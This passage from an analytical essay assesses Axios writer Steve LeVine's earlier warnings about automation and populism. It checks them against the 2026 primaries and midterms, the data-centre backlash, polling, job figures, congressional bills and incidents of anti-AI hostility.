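Three days later, Lichtenberg (2026) argued in *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani*, published in Fortune, that professionals who feared AI were "now voting" their frustration. That claim goes well beyond the Brookings analysis, which used votes from 2024 and came with a warning against causal claims. Lichtenberg also wrote that AI was automating the occupations of between 14% and 19% of Manhattan's workers, but Brookings gave that range for the most exposed Democratic counties as a group. It is also unclear whether the workers counted in Manhattan's score are the people who voted. Many of them live in other boroughs or in the suburbs, and Espaillat's district included Harlem, Washington Heights and part of the Bronx, far from the main office areas.

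The contest most directly about AI had the opposite result. In Manhattan's highly exposed 12th district, Alex Bores, nationally known for regulating AI through New York's RAISE Act, which he wrote, narrowly lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. Lasher led by 39% to 35% with 85% of votes counted, according to Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Bores had been the main target of Leading the Future, a political group funded by technology investors and executives, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against treating the result as a simple victory for that money.

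### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with gains too broad for local exposure to robots or AI to explain. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Republicans lost seats in Iowa, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Those states fit LeVine's picture of industrial decline, but this time the swing was against Trump's party. Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for the AI industry* (2026). The Republican losses in the industrial states suggest that economic discontent can hurt whichever party is in power, and need not tie voters there to right-wing populism.

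Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Axios ran a stronger headline, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026), a phrase from Brad Carson, co-founder of a group that campaigns for AI rules. But Curi wrote that the election "hinged on an affordability crisis".

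Two polls differ on how much AI influenced voters, probably because the first asked for the main influence on their vote, while the second let people rate AI alongside other concerns. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. A voter worried mostly about prices could name prices in the first poll and still call AI a major factor in the second, especially if they blamed data centres for a higher electricity bill.

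Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the morning after the vote had records favouring rapid AI adoption. Without the share among Republicans who kept their seats, this is little evidence that voters punished support for AI. The party's members generally leaned towards supporting data centres.

The clearest backlash was against data centres. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas, according to Mills. Voters complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. As LeVine expected, the backlash came from particular places, but these were places that house data centres, not necessarily those where automation threatens the most jobs. Bove notes that Nevada, for example, has attracted data centres, but it has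 the lowest AI exposure of any state on Brookings' measure.

Work was one concern. Members of Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same panel that younger union members in Michigan feared spending years training, and going into debt, for careers that AI might eliminate. This is one adviser's recollection, but it concerns the state where robots most plausibly changed the result in 2016, and it describes young working-class voters rather than the office workers who dominate the new map of exposure.

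## Were leaders complacent?

LeVine believed that leaders could still prevent much of the political damage from automation, and that most of them were not trying. In his newsletter, he argued that governments had no plan, that experts relied too readily on history, and that a strong job market hid the danger. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a government can lack a plan even if the experts are right that there will be plenty of jobs.

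### Governments without a plan

In Axios' *The coming jobs apocalypse* (2018), LeVine wrote that Congress and the Trump administration had no coherent response to a "widely forecast social and economic tsunami". The version Axios emailed to subscribers was blunter: "barely a peep from Washington".

Cities had begun to act on their own. Studies funded by the Rockefeller Foundation estimated that 338,000 people in Indianapolis and 650,000 in Phoenix, 35% of the workforce in each city, had jobs at high risk of automation. Arizona State University was starting to brief new students on likely job openings before they chose a subject. Indianapolis was preparing to link low-income workers to training for long-term jobs. These measures were small for a problem of that size, although the figures, like the 47% estimate, are measures of risk rather than forecasts of layoffs.

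LeVine went further in a television interview two weeks later. "We're not prepared at all," he said, according to KXLF's *America is unprepared for the "jobs apocalypse" automation will bring* (2018), adding that the country had "not even started talking" about how to retrain its workers. That was an exaggeration, since the Council on Foreign Relations had published its recommendations on retraining that spring and LeVine's newsletter had covered them.

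In July 2018 Trump set up a National Council for the American Worker to plan retraining, and he spoke at its first meeting on September 17. The newsletter's lead item that day, "Unready for automation", called the American discussion "embryonic". It reported on a study of large companies in 20 economies by the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. Two-thirds of the companies said they would retrain only their most skilled staff. Saadia Zahidi, the study's lead author, said that no company had the money to retrain all its vulnerable workers, and suggested that companies pool their resources. Employers who left people untrained may therefore have seen the problem but lacked the money to solve it, which made a government plan more important.

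In the July 2019 special edition, Axios quoted Frey as saying that governments "chose to overlook the costs of globalization and focus on the benefits", and that they must not do the same with automation.

### Experts who trusted history

The complaint about experts is clearest in Axios' *Relax about the robots ... or maybe not* (2018), an uncredited article that LeVine probably wrote. He accepted that predictions of a robot nightmare had been alarmist, but thought the reaction was "veering too sharply in the other direction". A flurry of reports said that the economy would create enough jobs for everyone robots displaced, as it had for two centuries. The McKinsey Global Institute had revived the line "Technology destroys jobs, but not work" from a 1966 government report.

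LeVine objected that nobody knew how long the new jobs would take to arrive or what they would pay. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that experts relied too much on history, since his own argument relies on it too. The optimists looked at two centuries of rising employment, while he and Frey looked at the decades British workers waited to benefit. His timetable also came from past inventions. Azeem Azhar, an adviser on AI at the consultancy Accenture, told him the full effect was 10 to 20 years away, judging by how slowly companies had adopted the internet and cloud computing.

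The article was weaker in explaining why experts were so calm. Roy Bahat, who runs the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta, said forecasters stay close to conventional wisdom to protect their credibility. He also thought "the reading and writing public" had missed the damage because automation wasn't yet affecting their own jobs. Both may be true, but forecasters' motives don't show that their forecasts are wrong.

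Many of the optimists were not complacent about the transition, either. McKinsey expected new occupations to more than offset the jobs lost by 2030, according to a summary by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2019). Yet McKinsey's Michael Chui called redeploying and retraining workers one of the "societal grand challenges" of the coming decades. In January 2019, Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) at Brookings wrote that the debate had swung from alarm to reassurance and was settling on a more mixed view, with "neither apocalypse nor utopia" ahead.

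The expert report closest to LeVine's position was *Automation and a Changing Economy* (McKay, Pollack and Fitzpayne, 2019), from the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation in Washington. It proposed policies to spread the gains from automation more widely. Fitzpayne told Axios that no one knew how many new jobs there would be, where they would be or how much they would pay. Axios contrasted the report with "largely glossy" studies that expected the usual recovery. But Aspen's earlier work, as Wladawsky-Berger summarized it, also accepted that automation creates jobs and raises living standards. Aspen differed from those studies mainly in giving more weight to the people who lose out in the transition.

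### What a strong job market can hide

Axios covered the Aspen report in April 2019 in *A jobs surge, then a technological disruption*, published on the morning of a monthly jobs report. Unemployment was 3.8%, and economists expected another surge in jobs and pay. Axios wrote that the coming disruption was "currently invisible" against this background.

A danger that does not show up in the figures is hard to test for, but the Aspen report offered a way to look for it. Workers who lost their jobs in the manufacturing layoffs of the early 1980s were still earning 15% to 20% less in their new work 20 years later. Such a loss can easily go unnoticed in national averages. If one worker in a hundred takes a 20% pay cut, average pay falls by only 0.2%, which ordinary pay rises can offset within a month. The unemployment rate does not reflect the loss once the worker finds any job.

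The finding measures the cost of losing a job for any reason, and the early 1980s also brought two recessions, so it can't show how much of the loss was due to machines. It does show, as LeVine's argument requires, that a later boom doesn't necessarily repair the damage.

A tight job market can also encourage employers to prepare, an advantage LeVine reported but made little of. Adam Roston, who ran the staffing company BlueCrew, said some companies were introducing training because workers were hard to find. But good times can make it easier for politicians to delay. Mark Hamrick, an economist at the financial site Bankrate, pointed out that Washington had taken some of its boldest economic action during the Great Depression, and hoped it wouldn't need another depression to act.

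### Alarm at Davos

In January 2019, LeVine and four colleagues spent a week at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. Axios (2019) credits him with reporting the two leading items of its special edition, on the failing world order and on capitalism.

LeVine found plenty of worry among leaders. In Axios' *At Davos, a reckoning for capitalism as practiced* (2019), he reported that the elites there accepted that the capitalist system was broken. A hedge fund chief told him they had to get ahead of the problem before it overtook them. According to Axios' *The old era is dead. Now we're grappling with the new one* (2019), members of the elite also thought the old order would keep unravelling even if Britain reversed Brexit and Trump lost in 2020. Christopher Eisgruber, the president of Princeton, expected people would then be angry and "thinking that the elections are illegitimate".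 Trump did lose, and in January 2021 supporters who believed the election had been stolen stormed the Capitol.

The evidence that executives feared unrest is thinner. Axios' *Deep Dive* reported that they seemed ready to change course to avert "social unrest and violence", but it attributed this to Brian Gallagher, who ran the charity United Way Worldwide and was describing other people's mood. Automation was not their only concern, either. Gallagher said they might have to slow the integration of the global economy, and LeVine listed antitrust action, regulation, Brexit and Trump among the things that had shaken them. The executives did tell Axios that AI and automation were making the transition more disruptive than earlier ones.

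Leaders were much less clear about what they would do. Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, told them to make dramatic changes rather than tinker. But LeVine wrote that executives and economists were often angered just to hear "capitalism" and "challenge" in the same sentence. Billionaires such as Michael Dell laughed at the idea of paying significantly higher taxes, according to Axios' *Billionaires start to lose their luster* (2019). The leaders thought the system was all but dead, so they were alarmed rather than complacent, but some of those best able to pay for a remedy did not want to.

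### LeVine's remedies and the case for faster automation

The newsletter had published its own programme the month before, in Axios' *Slowing the robot apocalypse*. It made four proposals:

- Governments, companies or both should make it a policy to develop machines that work with people, since this would not happen by itself.
- Government should lead a long-term training campaign, and companies should go back to training new workers, perhaps with the help of tax credits.
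- Students should get low-interest loans, and government should find a way to forgive existing college debt.
- Washington should fund research in AI, robotics and quantum computing aggressively, to stay ahead of China.

Only the first item on the list would directly slow the replacement of workers, and the fourth could speed it up. The list also includes no income support for people out of work, although the newsletter had recently covered the failings of unemployment insurance. Aspen's programme was broader. SSTI, a US organisation that promotes innovation policy, counted 22 proposals in it, including changes to the safety net as a whole.

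The tax credit for training was Robert Atkinson's idea. Atkinson, president of ITIF, the think tank that disputes the parallel with the Industrial Revolution, thought the greater danger was automating too slowly. He warned in Kaveh Waddell's item for the July 2019 edition that the US would lose market share if it did not automate "faster and better", and would face a crisis unless productivity growth rose to 2.5% or 3%. He had argued earlier, in Axios' *Why it's dangerous to fear the robot revolution*, that technology was eliminating jobs at a lower rate than at any time since 1850. He held that technology always destroys more jobs directly than it creates, but makes the people still working richer, and their spending creates demand for other workers.

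Vivek Wadhwa, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Waddell the opposite warning. If huge numbers of jobs disappeared in a decade or two, he said, the backlash would be so great that political leaders would "have to resort to populism" and "blame whoever they can".

Both claims can be true. Atkinson explains how the number of jobs recovers, but not whether the people laid off get the new jobs, or at what pay. Wadhwa's warning depends on losses coming too fast for people to adjust. They therefore disagree largely about speed, and a low rate of job destruction in the past cannot establish how fast AI will displace people.

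LeVine usually described angry voters turning to populists, but Wadhwa expected leaders already in office to adopt populism to avoid blame. Darrell West of Brookings, whom the newsletter had quoted in May 2018, was closer to LeVine and expected economic anxiety to produce populists in both parties. West also predicted that voters in the Midwestern Rust Belt would be the "kingmakers" of the next presidential election. Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania did decide the 2020 election, but they chose Joe Biden, a long-serving establishment Democrat.

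Some economists on the left rejected the premise that automation leads to joblessness or inequality. The Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* argued that there was no evidence for it. *The Robots Taking the Jobs Industry* (2019), from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, compared the "endless scare stories" about robots to economists' failure to see the housing bubble. If these critics are right, leaders who ignored robots were not neglecting the cause of low pay, and retraining alone would do little to raise pay.

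### How the forecasts turned out

The World Economic Forum projected in 2018 that machines' share of the work in the companies it studied would rise from 29% in 2017 to 42% in 2022 and 52% in 2025. Employment figures can't test this projection, because machines can do more of the work while the number of jobs stays the same or grows. The Forum also said that 75 million workers could lose their jobs to automation by 2022, while companies could create 133 million new ones. The second figure depended on workers getting an average of 101 days of retraining, and Zahidi stressed that condition. The pandemic disrupted labour markets in 2020, so later job totals are a poor test of either figure.

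*Slowing the robot apocalypse* made the bolder prediction that machines were "likelier than not" to wipe out a large portion of current US employment "by 2030 or so". That date is still ahead, but there was little sign of such losses by late 2026. In October, 163.6 million Americans had jobs and unemployment was 4.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employers had added an average of 48,000 jobs a month over the previous year. If few of the predicted losses have happened yet, machines would have to eliminate more than 300,000 jobs a month until the end of 2030 to replace even a tenth of those employed.

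Those totals are net, so they do not count people who lost one job and found another. They rule out mass joblessness so far, but many workers could still have been displaced. The industry figures don't show a general collapse of office work either. Professional and business services, which include much of the work most exposed to AI, had added 269,000 jobs since October 2025. But the information sector, which includes publishing and software, lost 33,000 between August and October.

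The next report was weaker. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. That cut is well within the survey's margin of error, since the bureau treats only changes of about 122,000 or more as statistically significant. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year.

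Economists disagreed about the jobs report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wanted a job had one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and noted that pay had risen by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. LeVine's warning about reassuring job figures applies well here, since unemployment is close to its April 2019 rate but hiring is slow and real pay is falling. However, the figures don't show that AI is the cause. For now, investment in AI is helping to add factory jobs, which rose by 13,000 in November.

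### Warnings from AI companies and bills in Congress

The most prominent warnings about jobs now come from people who build AI. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* reported on a 2025 conference where Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, repeated his prediction of a possible white-collar "bloodbath". He said it was not certain, but likely enough that the company felt it had to warn the world. His co-founder Jack Clark called for a policy response as large as the disruption they expected within five years.

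Such warnings also serve as advertising for AI. Azhar had told LeVine in 2018 that technology companies profit from promoting a faster future. But Amodei also suggested taxing AI companies, implicitly including his own, which went further than anything LeVine heard from the billionaires at Davos.

The White House economic adviser Jacob Helberg rejected the idea that the government must "hold the hands of every single person getting displaced", and trusted private industry to adapt. Two Democrats proposed more. Representative Ro Khanna suggested a public agency to hire young people for a few years so that their skills would not fade. Senator Mark Kelly wanted technology companies to pay into a trust fund for workers, and pointed out that AI companies need customers with jobs. LeVine had described near silence in Washington and complained that there was no agreed plan. Politicians are now discussing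 the problem, but they still have not agreed on a plan.

Six bills introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 explicitly addressed AI's effects on work, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* by the research group GovAI. The bills, which include the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act, mainly aim to collect better data and support training. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, or that pilot schemes and tax credits could grow fast enough if disruption came quickly. It also warns that overreacting could waste money.

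Training was one of LeVine's remedies, so the bills partly do what he asked. GovAI lists stronger unemployment insurance among the things a fuller response would need, and the Council on Foreign Relations had called for it in 2018. The bills resemble, at the national level, the cautious first steps LeVine saw in Phoenix and Indianapolis.

### Hostility and violence

Frey had predicted that people would vote against automation this time instead of rioting. Opponents of data centres did win almost every local ballot contest in November 2026, but a few people had already turned to violence.

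In April, authorities accused a 20-year-old Texas man of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Barr (2026) reported in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* that gunfire struck the house a few days later. In Indianapolis, someone reportedly shot at a councilman's home after a vote on a data centre and left the message "No Data Centers". Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that by September, local officials elsewhere were receiving threats and police were arresting residents at public meetings.

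These incidents look like the unrest that Gallagher said executives feared, but the known motives are mostly different. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reported from court documents that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had written about "our impending extinction". The Indianapolis message was about a building. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* cautions that such incidents do not prove a unified movement exists.

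Jobs feature more in what people say online. The Soufan Center (2025), which studies security threats, found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in discussions among the centres' opponents. It suggested that beliefs about AI's effects on employment could matter more than the effects themselves. If so, hostility could grow even while employment holds up. *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, comes closest to LeVine's argument. It holds that by reordering labour markets, AI is helping to create conditions that have historically preceded political violence. This is a theory about what may follow rather than a finding about the attacks of 2026.

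Nathaniel Persily, the Stanford law professor, gave a simpler reason for the hostility in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026). He said the last 20 years of technology had made many Americans doubt that they would be among the winners from AI. LeVine also looked to history and was not reassured. Experts quoted in Combs's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) add that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. If so, leaders who warn of mass job losses without offering any protection may be adding to the anger they fear.
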